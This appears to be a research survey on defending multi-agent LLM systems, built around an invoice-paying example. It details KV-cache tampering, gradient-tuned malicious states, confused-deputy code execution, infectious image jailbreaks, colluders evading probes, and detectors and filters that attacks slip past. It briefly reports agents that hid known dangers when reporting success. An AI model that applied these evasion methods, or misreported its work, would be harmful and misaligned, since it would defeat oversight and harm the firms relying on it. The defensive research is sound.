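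Neither comparison reveals a backdoor that was there from the start. Activations might, since Rose and colleagues cite work by Anthropic in which simple probes reliably detected models with such backdoors. A supplier who expected a probe like this could presumably also train the model to keep its activations inconspicuous. Even without that training, probes can become less effective when agents know they are being monitored. Rose and colleagues report a follow-up study in which probes still mostly ranked colluding agents above honest ones after the colluders learned about the monitoring, but in some cases detected far fewer colluders at a fixed threshold.

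### An agent that the attacker hosts

If the attacker runs the activation reader on their own server, the defender can't trust the reported activations, which could come from an honest copy of the model while the message comes from somewhere else.

If a model's weights are public, the firm can check what the host ran. Under *TOPLOC* (2025), the host supplies a compressed record of the model's last activations, and the firm reruns the same input on its own copy and compares the result with the record. A mismatch can expose a different model or a hidden system prompt. As *TensorCommitments* (2026) points out, this requires the weights and a lot of GPU memory, and a firm with both could host the reader itself. Rerunning only a sample would take less computation, but a firm that checked 1 invoice in 20 would miss a single tampered response 95% of the time.

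A zero-knowledge proof would let the firm verify the computation without repeating it or seeing the weights, but generating such proofs has been far too slow. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a Llama-2 model with 13 billion parameters, and a model makes a pass for every token it generates. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims to produce proofs that anyone can check on an ordinary processor and that also cover hidden prompts. Even a perfect proof would establish only that the declared model processed the declared input, so it would not detect a forged invoice in that input or a backdoor in the declared weights.

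## How can agents that exchange hidden states be protected?

The defences described so far are for agents that send each other text. The sender turns its internal state into words, and the receiver turns those words back into numbers. Some newer systems use latent communication, in which agents skip both steps and send their hidden states directly, usually as KV caches. This can save time and preserve information, but neither a person nor a text filter can read the messages.

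### What a KV cache holds

For every token in a text, each layer of a language model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. To process the next token, the layer computes a third list, the query *q*, and uses it to mix the stored values:

output = Σ *a*ⱼ*v*ⱼ, with weights *a*ⱼ proportional to exp(*q*·*k*ⱼ/√*d*).

Here *k*ⱼ and *v*ⱼ are the key and value of token *j*, and *d* is the length of a key. The key determines how much attention an earlier token gets, and the value determines what that token contributes. Neither changes once the model has computed it, so the model stores both in the KV cache instead of recomputing them for every new token.

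*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) introduced LatentMAS, in which one agent hands its whole cache to the next. An agent first "thinks" for a fixed number of steps by feeding its last layer's output back in as the next input, without choosing any words. The next agent puts the resulting cache in front of its own and continues as if it had done the reading and thinking itself. Only the last agent writes text. Across nine benchmarks, LatentMAS was up to 14.6% more accurate than the baselines, which included single models and groups that exchanged text. But on one set of science questions, it scored between 0.3 percentage points below the text groups and 2.2 above, depending on the model. It generated 71% to 84% fewer tokens than the text groups and ran about four times as fast.

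The caches are very large. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, has 36 layers with 8 heads each, and every head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each for every token. At two bytes per number, that is about 147 kilobytes for a token that takes up a few bytes as text. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of latent communication, lists LatentMAS and another method that sends whole caches as the ones that transmit the most data.

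To use this method, the firm would have to run all four agents on the same open model, because a cache normally works only in the model that produced it and the interfaces of the firm's commercial models return only text. An attacker who downloaded the open model would then have the weights of every agent. The firm would also lose the protection that summaries offer, because the reader's cache covers everything the reader has read, including any instruction hidden in an invoice.

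The reader could still send a short text alongside its cache so that people can follow its work. But the coordinator would compute its answer from the cache, and nothing guarantees that the text matches the cache. The text might read "Hold, the account number is new" while the cache makes the coordinator more likely to pay.

### Attacks on the handoff

In *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) distinguish attacks on the hidden states inside an agent from attacks on the caches passed between agents. Their attacker knows the topology, the agents' roles and how the system works, and can see hidden states saved from earlier runs. The attacker can alter a hidden state or a cache while the system is running, but cannot alter the prompts, the visible messages, the models' weights or the final agent. Someone who had broken into the firm's servers might have this access,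 as might the supplier of the software that moves the caches.

Wang and colleagues tested whether altered hidden states could reproduce the effect of a text attack without any malicious text. Four Qwen3-4B agents solved 87% of a set of school mathematics problems without interference. In the most damaging settings they found, changing both the keys and the values in one handoff reduced accuracy to between 43% and 50%, while the same kind of change inside an agent left it between 69% and 87%. The median setting for handoffs left accuracy at 81%.

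Wang and colleagues conclude that handoffs are more vulnerable than agents' internal states, but this did not hold for every attack. A stronger method, which optimizes the change instead of averaging over past runs, reduced accuracy in mathematics to 3–20% when it altered handoffs and to 20–29% when it altered states inside agents. On programming tasks, however, it reduced accuracy from 60% to 3% when it altered the refiner's own states, but only to 46% when it altered the cache that the refiner passed on. The firm would have to protect both the machines that run its agents and the connections between them.

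Any large enough change to a cache might break a model, so the experiments included several controls. Random changes of the same strength in the same handoffs left accuracy between 72% and 90%. Changes derived from the differences between ordinary runs left it above 90%. Most of the wrong answers were properly formed, and the altered handoffs kept 92% of their effect on new problems. The changes therefore seem to carry something specific to the attack.

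Wang and colleagues also tried a simple detector that compares the size of the hidden states in each layer with their size in normal runs. It caught 85% of altered handoffs at the lowest attack strength and 94% at twice that strength, and wrongly flagged about 4% of normal ones. It caught only about 5% of the weakest changes made inside agents, no better than its false-alarm rate. None of these attacks was designed to avoid the detector.

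### One compromised specialist

*When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) reports the most direct test of a group with a compromised member. A planner works out what evidence a question needs. About four specialists each hold some evidence the others lack. Each sends a coordinator a short visible statement, called a commitment, and its full KV cache. A verifier can read the commitments and exclude a specialist, but it cannot interpret the caches. The coordinator then gives the final answer.

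The attacker controls one specialist and has one of three levels of access. At the first level, the attacker can only make the specialist write false statements. At the second, the attacker can also overwrite the specialist's hidden states. At the third, the attacker can also compute gradients through the coordinator, which requires white-box access to the coordinator's model.

The main tests used Qwen3-4B and 65 questions from HiddenBench, a benchmark that splits the necessary evidence among several agents. Without an attack, the group's answer exactly matched the answer key on 22 questions (33.8%) when agents exchanged caches and 15 (23.1%) when they exchanged text. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in seven (*p* = 0.14).

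Caches also did better in larger tests. On 7,405 questions from HotPotQA, they raised the share of exact matches from 24.4% to 45.0% with Qwen3-4B, and from 37.8% to 52.8% with Qwen3-8B. However, text was at a disadvantage in this comparison, because the text specialists sent only short commitments of at most 32 tokens, while the caches covered all of their evidence. On HiddenBench, a single agent that read all the evidence as text got 18 questions right, which is too close to the caches' 22 to show that caches beat full text.

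The coordinator's answers depended on the caches. In a separate run, Brito and Baquero left out one specialist at a time, and for 10 of the 21 questions the group had answered correctly, removing a particular specialist made the answer wrong. Because the caches have this much influence, they are also useful to an attacker.

### Filtering suspicious states

The table shows the share of exact matches on the 65 questions when one specialist is compromised. Without an attack, the share was 32.3% in these runs.

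| What the specialist does | No defence | Verifier reads commitments | Filter on size of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for a false answer | 23.1% | 20.0% | – |
| Sends random hidden states | 0% | 15.4% | 33.8% |
| Makes its hidden states eight times larger | 0% | 13.8% | 38.5% |
| Tunes its hidden states with gradients | 7.7% | – | 7.7% |

Reading the commitments helped little when the specialist argued for a false answer. The verifier rejected 33 of the 65 malicious commitments but also 89 of the 188 honest ones, which is barely better than chance. Reading them helped somewhat against corrupted states, probably because a verifier that rejects about half of all specialists will often reject the bad one by luck.

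The size filter computes the ratio of each specialist's key magnitude to the median of the others and rejects at most one specialist, if its ratio is above 1.25. It rejected every random or enlarged state and no honest ones. It did equally well on HotPotQA, rejecting all 7,405 malicious specialists in each test. But Brito and Baquero chose the threshold after seeing the data, and the limit of one rejection matched the number of attackers. With two corrupted specialists, a limit of one left many attacks in place, and a limit of two removed about half of the evidence.

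An attacker who knows about the filter can keep the states at a normal size. Random states of normal size did no harm, so the crude attacks had worked only because their states were too large. States tuned with gradients also stayed within the normal range, but they reduced exact matches from 21 (32.3%) to 5 (7.7%), and the filter rejected none of them. On 100 HotPotQA questions, the same attack reduced exact matches from 47% to 16%, and the filter again rejected none of the states.

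Gradients often add little to an attack when agents communicate in text, but this attack on hidden states depended on them. The attacker had to tune the states separately for each question. States tuned on a neighbouring question left exact matches at 24.6%, and a single change applied to all questions did no harm. Tuning the states for each question requires the coordinator's weights and probably a good idea of what the honest specialists will send.

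Brito and Baquero then trained a classifier, which they call a sanitizer, to recognise malicious states. It raised exact matches from 12.3% to 16.9% against states that were gradient-tuned without accounting for the sanitizer. When the attacker also tuned the states to evade it, exact matches fell to 9.2%, compared with 10.8% when the system dropped the same number of specialists at random. That difference is one question, so it doesn't show that the sanitizer is worse than chance. The sanitizer also rejected none of the 65 malicious states, which is stronger evidence against it.

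Detecting outliers is also risky when agents hold different evidence, because an honest specialist may look unusual if it has read something the others haven't. Rules for outvoting a compromised agent have the same problem.

### Signing the cache

If an attacker alters a cache after an honest agent has sent it, the firm only has to check that the cache is the one the agent sent, without judging whether its contents look normal. Brito and Baquero do this with an HMAC, a standard way of authenticating data with a secret key.

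The sender first runs the cache through SHA-256, a function that turns any data into a 256-bit fingerprint. Changing a single number in the cache gives a completely different fingerprint. The sender then writes a manifest, a short record that contains

- the specialist's identity
- the question and session
- the model
- a fingerprint of the visible commitment
- the shape and format of the cache
- the fingerprint of the cache itself.

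A fingerprint alone would not stop an attacker, who could alter the cache and compute a new one. The sender therefore uses a secret key *k*, which it shares with the receiver, to compute a tag for the manifest *m*:

tag = SHA-256((*k* ⊕ *a*) ‖ SHA-256((*k* ⊕ *b*) ‖ *m*)).

The symbol ‖ joins two pieces of data, ⊕ combines them bit by bit, and *a* and *b* are public constants. The receiver computes the cache's fingerprint and compares it with the one in the manifest. It then computes the tag with its own copy of the key and compares it with the tag it received. If either differs, it rejects the cache before the coordinator uses it. Anyone without the key has only a negligible chance of producing a valid tag for a changed manifest.

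The other entries stop an attacker from reusing genuine data. A cache from last month's invoice has the wrong session, and a cache that belongs to a different commitment has the wrong text fingerprint. Each specialist should also have its own key, because with a shared key a compromised reader could sign caches as the checker.

The check accepted all 774 honest payloads and rejected all 295 that had been tampered with. Brito and Baquero had not saved the full caches from their earlier attacks, so this test replayed recorded identities and descriptions of the caches. In separate tests on actual caches, the check rejected a change to a single value, an eightfold enlargement, reversed signs, a wrong session and a wrong key. The perfect scores are unsurprising because the check is exact. Unlike the monitors in earlier sections, it would not overwhelm the firm with false alarms. However, the firm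 would have to sign a cache after any compression or rounding, because these change its fingerprint.

After a cache is rejected, the coordinator can drop that specialist or use its visible commitment instead. On HiddenBench, dropping the specialist gave 33.8% exact matches, and using the commitment gave 18.5%. On the 100 HotPotQA questions, the two options were about equal, at 45% and 46%. The firm couldn't drop the reader so easily, because no other agent in its original arrangement has seen the invoice. It would have to run the reader again or hold the payment.

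An HMAC, like any signature, can't protect against a malicious cache that the compromised agent signs itself. The reader needs its key to sign honest caches, and an attacker who controls the reader can use the same key to sign malicious ones. The fingerprint matches because the cache hasn't changed since the reader signed it, and the tag is valid because the reader's own key produced it.

This limit applies to the most damaging attack in the experiments. Brito and Baquero report that dropping the gradient-tuned states restored most of the lost performance, but they assumed that a check had already identified those states as altered in transit. If the specialist had produced and signed the states, the coordinator would have accepted them. Signing would also fail to stop an invoice with hidden instructions, because an uncompromised reader would process it and sign the result.

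Rerunning the reader's input on a trusted copy of the model, as in *TOPLOC*, would catch some malicious caches, but it would repeat the computation that sharing the cache was meant to avoid.

### A watermark inside the cache

Beheshti and Xu (2026), in *KVMARK*, put the check inside the cache. The sender adds small positive or negative numbers to 16 of the 128 dimensions of the keys and values, in every layer. A secret key determines which dimensions change and in which direction. For a value *v*, the watermarked value is

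*ṽ* = *v* + *α**σ*,

where *σ* is +1 or −1 and *α* is the strength, 0.03 in the middle layers. The verifier knows the signs and multiplies each number by the expected one. The watermark then always points the same way and adds up, while the natural values mostly cancel out. The result is a score near zero if the watermark is missing, and KVMARK accepts a cache whose score is above 0.01.

In 1,500 handoffs between Qwen3-4B agents, every genuine cache scored at least 0.291, and no cache scored above 0.007 when the verifier used a wrong key. The watermark had little effect on the agents' accuracy, which rose from 92.0% to 92.4% in school mathematics and fell from 71% to 69% on medical questions. Both changes are within the variation expected by chance.

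Beheshti and Xu also report 100% detection under every tampering attack they tried, but their scores don't support this. The table gives average scores and the group's accuracy in mathematics. The "learned shifts" are changes derived from attacked runs, as in *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind*.

| Change to the cache | Score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.307 | 92.4% |
| Learned shift in keys and values, strength 2 | 0.302 | 1.4% |
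| Learned shift in values, strength 8 | 0.280 | 43.2% |
| Noise in values, strength 0.5 | 0.291 | 0.0% |
| Noise in keys and values, strength 4 | 0.036 | 1.0% |

All of these scores are above 0.01, so KVMARK would accept the altered caches as genuine. The "detection" showed only that the watermark was still there. This follows from the design, because adding something to a watermarked cache does not remove the watermark. A higher threshold would catch the heavy noise but not the learned shift at strength 2, which changes the score by less than it normally varies between handoffs.

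The test for locating tampering has a similar problem. It flagged all 17 altered layers and none of the 19 others, but it compared each cache with its unaltered version across 500 examples. A firm that had the unaltered cache could compare the two directly and wouldn't need a watermark.

KVMARK works better when an attacker replaces a cache entirely, because a replacement made without the key has no valid watermark. An attacker could instead reuse a genuine cache from another question. This worked in all 500 attempts when the key stayed the same across questions, but in only 1 of 500 when the key also depended on the question.

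KVMARK can also reveal some compromised agents. Each agent adds to the cache without changing what earlier agents put there, so the planner's watermark should still be present at the end. When a compromised agent discarded its input and sent invented content with its own valid watermark, the planner's watermark was missing in at least 99% of cases. HMACs could probably do the same if every agent signed its own part of the cache. Neither method would catch a compromised agent that kept its input and added something malicious, as Beheshti and Xu acknowledge for KVMARK. They say KVMARK stops attacks that use states of normal size, but their experiments don't include Brito and Baquero's gradient-tuned states.

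The watermark also requires all agents to have the same model architecture, and it depends on each token's position. It survives rounding to lower precision, but compression that removes tokens triggers false alarms. Such compression is attractive because the caches are large. *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay* (Li, An and Du, 2026), for example, keeps only 10% to 20% of the positions. Adding and checking the watermark took 0.38 seconds for a cache of 14 tokens, and the time grows in proportion to length. At that rate, a cache of 1,900 tokens, about the average amount sent per question in Brito and Baquero's test, would take around 50 seconds. Beheshti and Xu expect a better implementation to be much faster.

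### Keeping private data out of the cache

Signatures and watermarks do not keep a cache secret. If the reader were compromised, it might learn confidential supplier data from caches that the honest agents sent it. *LCGuard* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by changing the cache before an agent sends it.

LCGuard trains two networks against each other. A decoder tries to reconstruct the sender's private input from the cache, and a transformation changes the cache so that the decoder fails but the receiving agents can still do their task. The transformation minimises

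*L*(task) − *β* *L*(reconstruction),

where each *L* is an error and *β* sets how much privacy matters. The decoder meanwhile tries to make the reconstruction error as small as possible. One version protects each agent's cache separately. The other considers all the caches together, because an attacker may be able to combine harmless-looking pieces from several agents.

With four Qwen3-4B agents, attackers recovered private information from unprotected caches in 87.1% of cases. The full version of LCGuard reduced this to 21.6%, while the helpfulness score fell from 0.78 to 0.71. Adding random noise was worse on both measures, with attacks succeeding in 33.2% of cases and helpfulness falling to 0.29. Training agents not to reveal private information in their output hardly helped, because the information was still in the caches.

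The protection depends on the decoder. In a separate test, attacks succeeded in 28.5% of cases with a small decoder and 36.5% with the largest, and an attacker with more computing power might do better. Some of the figures also look doubtful because, for Qwen3-8B and Llama-8B, the attack success and helpfulness scores are identical to three decimal places on two benchmarks for all five methods. Separate measurements would hardly ever agree so exactly.

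LCGuard doesn't check caches for malicious states, so it doesn't protect against a reader that sends them. The firm could combine it with an HMAC by transforming each cache and then signing the result.

### When the agents run on different models

Mixing models can make an attack harder to transfer, but agents on different models can exchange caches only through a mapper, a small program that translates one model's cache into another's, and this adds a new weakness. *Latent-in-the-Middle* (Baser, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested the injection-resistant Meta-SecAlign-8B. The model followed 0.4% of injected instructions when it read the content itself, but up to 44.2% when a smaller model read the content and passed on its cache. Models learn to resist attacks in the form they normally process, and a translated cache looks different.

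White-box access also became more useful to the attacker. Text tuned with gradients through the smaller model, the mapper and the receiving model made the receiver comply with harmful requests in 92.5% of cases, compared with 37.5% for ordinary GCG against the receiver alone.

Baser and colleagues propose HandoffGuard, which corrects a translated cache before the receiver uses it. When an attacker controlled the sending model, HandoffGuard brought the success rate for harmful requests to within 4.5 percentage points of the rate without a handoff. It is also one of the few defences in this area that has been tested against an adaptive attacker. An attacker who knew about HandoffGuard and retrained the sending model still succeeded, though at considerable cost.

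### Going back to text

The simplest defence is to stop exchanging caches. The table compares this with the main alternatives.

| Defence | Cache altered in transit | Compromised agent sends a malicious cache | Private data in the cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size filter | Caught only if unusually large | Caught only if unusually large | Not protected |
| HMAC | Caught | Not caught | Not protected |
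| KVMARK | Replacement caught, other changes often missed | Caught only if the agent discards earlier agents' work | Not protected |
| LCGuard | Not caught | Not caught | Harder to recover |
| Text only | No cache to alter, but messages still need signing | Agent can send only words | Receiver sees only what the text contains |

If the agents exchanged text instead of hidden states, a compromised reader agent could still report a false account number or argue for payment, and M-Spoiler shows how well an agent can mislead others with words alone. But the attacker could no longer tune thousands of continuous values directly, and the other agents, the filters and the firm's employees could all read what the reader agent sent.

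Brito and Baquero also ran text versions of their attacks. Under these, the text groups answered between 27.7% and 32.3% of the questions correctly, while corrupted states reduced the accuracy of the groups that exchanged caches to zero. The two kinds of attack differ too much for a direct comparison. The text groups scored higher under attack than without one (23.1%), which suggests that 65 questions are too few to measure small effects.

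Passing on a cache saves the most computation when agents would otherwise have to reread the same long documents. The analyst and the checker need only an amount, a date and an account number, which take a few dozen tokens, so the firm would lose very little by using text. Text also lets the firm check the account number as soon as the reader reports it, by comparing it with the one the supplier has confirmed. With caches, the firm would have no number to compare until the coordinator wrote the payment instruction.

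## Can isolation contain a compromised agent?

Comparing account numbers stops one kind of false report, but an attacker who controls the reader can try many others. Isolation is meant to limit the damage from all of them. Before an attack, the firm can restrict what each agent can reach and what information may trigger a payment. During an attack, it can cut off the compromised agent and repair what that agent has already affected.

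### Giving each agent only what it needs

Under the principle of least privilege, each part of a system gets only the access its task requires. The table shows how this applies to the firm's six agents. A purchase order is the firm's own record of what it ordered and at what price.

| Agent | Needs | Doesn't need |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | The current invoice | The supplier file, earlier invoices |
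| Analyst | The extract, the purchase order | The payment tool, the right to edit the supplier file |
| Checker | The extract, the company policy | The payment tool, the right to edit the supplier file |
| Records agent | The supplier file | The right to change a confirmed account number without an employee's approval |
| Coordinator | The specialists' verdicts | The bank password |
| Payer | The payment tool, for confirmed accounts and limited amounts | The invoice |

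The firm has to enforce these limits outside the models, for example by having the file server reject the reader agent's password. An attacker who controls the agent can make it ignore a system prompt that tells it to leave the supplier file alone, but the server will still refuse it access.

Each agent needs its own credentials as well as its own signing key, so that an intruder on the reader's server can't act as the payer. The firm can then cancel the reader's credentials without stopping the other five agents. Running each agent in its own container, a closed environment with its own files and network connections, also keeps an intruder away from the other agents' prompts and keys.

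Fixed limits cap the loss even before anyone notices the attack. If the payer can send at most 20,000 euros a day, an attacker who goes unnoticed for three days can misdirect at most 60,000 euros, however good the attack is.

The firm should also test whether its barriers hold. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in its *Brief independent investigation* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI evaluation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although no outside attacker was involved.

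### Borrowing another agent's authority

Least privilege achieves little if an agent without access can ask one that has it to act on its behalf. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that misuses its authority on someone else's behalf. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov found this problem in AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, three popular frameworks for building multi-agent systems (*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, 2025).

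In the experiments, the attacker controls only a web page or a file, and all the agents are honest. One agent reads the attacker's content and passes on a misleading status report. The coordinator trusts the report because it comes from another agent, and the system then runs the attacker's code. The attacker doesn't have to persuade any agent that the code is harmless, since each seems to be solving a routine problem.

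Triedman and colleagues tested four models from 2024. With GPT-4o, an attack through a web page succeeded in 58% to 90% of attempts, depending on the framework and how it coordinated the agents. When a user directly asked GPT-4o systems to run the same kind of code, the systems refused 72% of the time and never ran it. Earlier prompt injections, which put instructions in content that an agent reads, worked in at most 1% of attempts. A system can therefore do what an attacker wants even if its model resists both direct requests and injected instructions.

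The averages over all models are less reliable than these figures. Triedman and colleagues report averages of 45% to 64%, but at least one must be wrong. They give an average of 58% for a version of AutoGen in which the agents take turns, which is lower than the rate for any of the four models there (60% to 100%).

A refusal or warning helps only if it reaches the agent that makes the decision. In several CrewAI runs, the agent responsible for code recognised that the code was malicious and wrote warnings next to it, but then reported success to the coordinator without mentioning the danger. The coordinator then ordered the agent to run the code.

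Containers didn't solve the problem, because agents need some of the user's data inside the container to do their work. On CrewAI, an attack that sends out personal data succeeded in 3% to 65% of attempts, depending on the models and on whether the attacker used a file or a web page.

The firm's reader agent could use another agent's permissions in much the same way. It can't edit the supplier file, but it could report that a supplier has changed banks. If the coordinator forwards this and the records agent accepts every request from the coordinator, the reader agent can edit the file indirectly. Requests to the records agent need to identify where they originally came from.

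### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control tracks where data came from by attaching a label to every piece of it. An ordinary program then uses the labels to decide whether an action may go ahead. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) built the FIDES system on this principle in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*.

In its simplest form, FIDES labels data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U). Anything computed from several inputs gets the label

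*ℓ* = *ℓ*₁ ⊔ *ℓ*₂ ⊔ … ⊔ *ℓ*ₙ,

where *ℓ*₁ to *ℓ*ₙ are the inputs' labels and ⊔ gives U if any of them is U. A basic policy then allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the decision to take it and all its details are trusted.

Under this policy, the reader can't use honest agents to make its output look trustworthy. An invoice comes from outside the firm, so it is U, and so is the extract the reader makes from it. The analyst's and the checker's verdicts are also U, because both agents have read the extract, so even three votes to pay would not release the money. The same policy would probably have stopped many of the attacks on AutoGen and the other frameworks, because their coordinators acted on reports derived from untrusted content. To do so, it would have to cover status reports and error messages as well as the data agents pass on.

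Labels can also protect confidential data. FIDES can label each document with the people allowed to read it, and a text based on two documents may go only to people allowed to read both. If Anna and Ben may read a contract, and Ben and Clara may read a price list, only Ben may receive a summary of the two.

Applied strictly, these rules would stop a lot of useful work. An agent that had read a single email from outside could no longer send a message, because everything it wrote afterwards would be untrusted. FIDES therefore hides untrusted data from the agent that plans the work. It stores the data under a name, such as "email 1", and shows the planner only that name. If a user asks the system to forward three emails to a colleague, the planner can choose the tool and the recipient without reading the emails, so its decision is trusted even though their contents are not.

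If the user wants a summary, FIDES gives the emails to a second model that cannot use tools. This model can also answer questions about hidden data in a fixed format, such as yes or no. The label includes the format, so the firm can accept an untrusted yes or no for some purposes while rejecting untrusted free text.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduces CaMeL, which also separates planning from reading. One model turns the user's request into a short program before it sees any untrusted data. A second model, again without tools, extracts values from that data. An interpreter runs the program and checks where each value came from and where it may go. Untrusted data, such as an invoice, can therefore supply values to the program but can't add steps to it.

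### What the labels cost

Both systems were tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out office tasks while some of the content it reads contains attacks. CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

FIDES stopped every attack in the benchmark when Costa and colleagues turned on suitable policies. Without these policies, attacks still got through, so hiding the data was not enough. With the policies on and GPT-4o as the model, FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent under the same kind of enforcement. With o1, a model trained to reason at length, the advantage was 16%. With the policies off, FIDES was 6.3% less useful than the basic agent because of its extra steps.

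These results come from single agents, and FIDES's guarantee covers only direct data flows. An outsider who can see which tools an agent calls may still learn something from its choices. For example, if the firm pays one supplier early and holds another's invoice, the suppliers can draw conclusions from that.

The guarantee also assumes that nobody has tampered with the model. In FIDES, a model's output gets the label of its input. If an attacker had altered the coordinator's weights, the coordinator could read only trusted data and still order a fraudulent payment, which FIDES would label as trusted. If the firm doesn't fully trust a model, it should therefore label all of that model's output as untrusted, regardless of what the model has read. The payment check then works even if the attacker controls the reader completely, because the check runs outside the reader and doesn't rely on the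 reader working correctly.

### Safe actions based on false answers

Paying an invoice is a difficult case for information-flow control because the right action depends on untrusted data. The firm has to use some untrusted information from the invoice to decide whether to pay and how much. Forwarding three emails, by contrast, takes the same steps whatever they contain.

The firm could limit what the reader returns by using a fixed format, as in *AgentSys*, that allows only the amount, the date and a supplier chosen from a list of confirmed suppliers. A program would then look up the account number. Under strict tracking, even this number would be labeled untrusted (U), because the program used an untrusted name to look it up. The firm would have to add an exception for suppliers chosen from the list.

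Choosing one of the 500 suppliers on the list conveys about 9 bits of information, since 2⁹ is 512, and an amount up to 99,999.99 euros conveys about 23 bits. A free-text note of 200 characters could convey as many as 1,600. The supplier and amount fields therefore leave hardly any room for an instruction, and there is no field for the attacker's account number.

Even a small amount of information can cause a lot of harm. A single yes or no is enough to approve a payment. A fully controlled reader could also report 4,900 euros instead of 4,200, choose the wrong supplier or describe last month's invoice as new. Information-flow control cannot detect that these answers are false, and an attacker who is a confirmed supplier could profit from them.

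The remaining checks have to use information the reader can't influence. A program could compare the supplier and the amount with the purchase order, reject any order the firm has already paid, and send everything else to an employee. As with false alarms, having to approve too many payments would make the employee careless, so this works best if most genuine invoices match a purchase order exactly, though for those the firm would hardly need the reader's judgement.

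### When repairs outpace the spread

If an attack gets past these barriers, it may spread from agent to agent. Gu, Zheng and colleagues (*Agent Smith*, 2024) worked out when such a spread dies down on its own. They studied large groups of agents that chat in pairs, show each other images and store those images in memory. The attacker has the weights of the agents' shared model and uses gradients to tune one image so that an agent that retrieves it behaves harmfully and shows it to its next partner.

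Let *c* be the share of agents that have the image in memory. In each round, the agents form random pairs, and one member of each pair shows the other an image. The probability that the sender has the harmful image and the receiver does not is *c*(1 − *c*), and *β* is the probability that the image then infects the receiver. Since there are half as many pairs as agents, new infections raise the share by *βc*(1 − *c*)/2 per round. Infected agents also recover with probability *γ*, for instance because newer images push the harmful one out of memory. Together this gives

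d*c*/d*t* = *βc*(1 − *c*)/2 − *γc* = *c*[(*β*/2 − *γ*) − *βc*/2].

If *β* is at most 2*γ*, the expression in square brackets is negative whenever any agent is infected, so the infection dies out. If *β* is greater than 2*γ*, the infected share of agents settles at 1 − 2*γ*/*β*.

Suppose 1% of the agents are infected, *β* is 0.8 and *γ* is 0.1. The infected share reaches 50% after about 17 rounds and levels off at 75%. If faster repairs raise *γ* to 0.5, 2*γ* exceeds *β*, and the share falls from 1% to about 0.1% in 20 rounds. If half of the agents were infected at the start, only 2.5% would still be infected after 20 rounds.

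This result assumes that every infected agent can recover, which is not true of an agent that the attacker controls permanently. Suppose 1% of the agents are of this kind. The infected share then stops changing when new infections equal recoveries among the other agents:

0.4*c*(1 − *c*) = 0.5(*c* − 0.01).

The solution is *c* ≈ 0.043. About 3% of the agents would be honest but infected at any time, even though *β* is below 2*γ*. Repairing the honest agents keeps the infection small, but the firm has to cut off the compromised agent to end it.

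In simulations by Gu and colleagues, harmful images infected nearly all agents in groups of 256 by the 24th round. The researchers used LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, and tuned each image on 512 chat records from a separate group of 64 agents. Hand-written malicious instructions, in text or inside an image, infected no agents, so this attack needed gradients. The largest simulation had a million agents and started with 1,024 of them infected to save computing power. The image reached almost all of them within 32 rounds. Starting with one infected agent would have taken about 14 more rounds at the fastest possible rate of spread.

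Agents that stored fewer images recovered faster, which slowed the attack but didn't stop it. When each agent stored ten images, 78% to 90% of the agents were behaving harmfully in round 16, depending on how the attacker had altered the image. When each stored two, the figure was 44% to 56%, but it still reached 90% by about round 24. Mixing models didn't help when the attacker knew both. In a group that was half LLaVA and half InstructBLIP, an image tuned on both models infected almost every agent.

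Gu and colleagues left open how to build a practical defence that keeps *β* below 2*γ*. *Cowpox* (2025) proposed one that spreads the same way as the attack. A few agents create a "cure", an image that other agents retrieve in preference to the harmful one and then pass on. This protects agents that haven't met the attack yet and helps infected ones recover. It doesn't work on an agent whose software the attacker runs, because that agent can ignore the cure.

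The firm's six agents don't meet at random, so the equation can't predict how an attack would spread among them. But it's probably still true that slow repairs can leave an attack in place indefinitely, and that the firm should find its source before it starts repairing the other agents.

### Replacing attackers and repairing the misled

Isolating a compromised agent doesn't undo its influence on the other agents. *INFA-Guard* therefore treats attackers and the honest agents they have misled as two separate groups. In a preliminary test, attacks succeeded more often in the third round when a defence dealt only with the attackers than when it dealt with both groups. The success rate was 11% higher for poisoned memory and 30% higher for tool attacks.

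INFA-Guard is a graph monitor like G-Safeguard, but it also tracks how each agent's messages change over time. An honest agent usually changes its position when an attacker persuades it, whereas the attacker has held the same position from the start. The detector estimates the probability that each agent is an attacker and the probability that it has been misled.

It also uses the fact that somebody must have misled the agent. During training, each agent adds a penalty of

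*p*(1 − *a*)²(1 − *b*)²,

where *p* is the estimated probability that the agent has been misled. Among the agents it exchanges messages with, *a* is the highest probability of being an attacker and *b* the highest probability of having been misled. If *p* is 0.8, *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.2, the penalty is only 0.005, because there is a likely culprit nearby. If *a* and *b* are both 0.1, it rises to 0.52. This reasoning fails if the attacker's text reaches every agent directly, as in M-Spoiler, because an agent can then be misled without a compromised neighbour.

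INFA-Guard replaces each attacker with a copy of the agent it trusts most, including that agent's model, role, memory and tools. It also uses a language model to rewrite the misled agents' replies. In groups of GPT-4o-mini agents linked at random, this reduced the share of agents that gave wrong or malicious answers from 68% to 2% for tool attacks and from 38% to 6% for poisoned memory. It was less effective against malicious prompts on common-sense questions, where the share fell from 59% to 23%. In a group of 50 agents, much larger than those it was trained on, the share fell from 17% to 9%.

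Part of this improvement may come from the model that rewrites the replies. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, but the rewriting model was the stronger GPT-4o and was instructed to give the correct answer, so it may have solved some questions itself instead of just removing the attacker's influence. INFA-Guard increased input tokens by 7% and output tokens by 9%. The cost would rise by considerably more than 9%, because GPT-4o costs many times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini.

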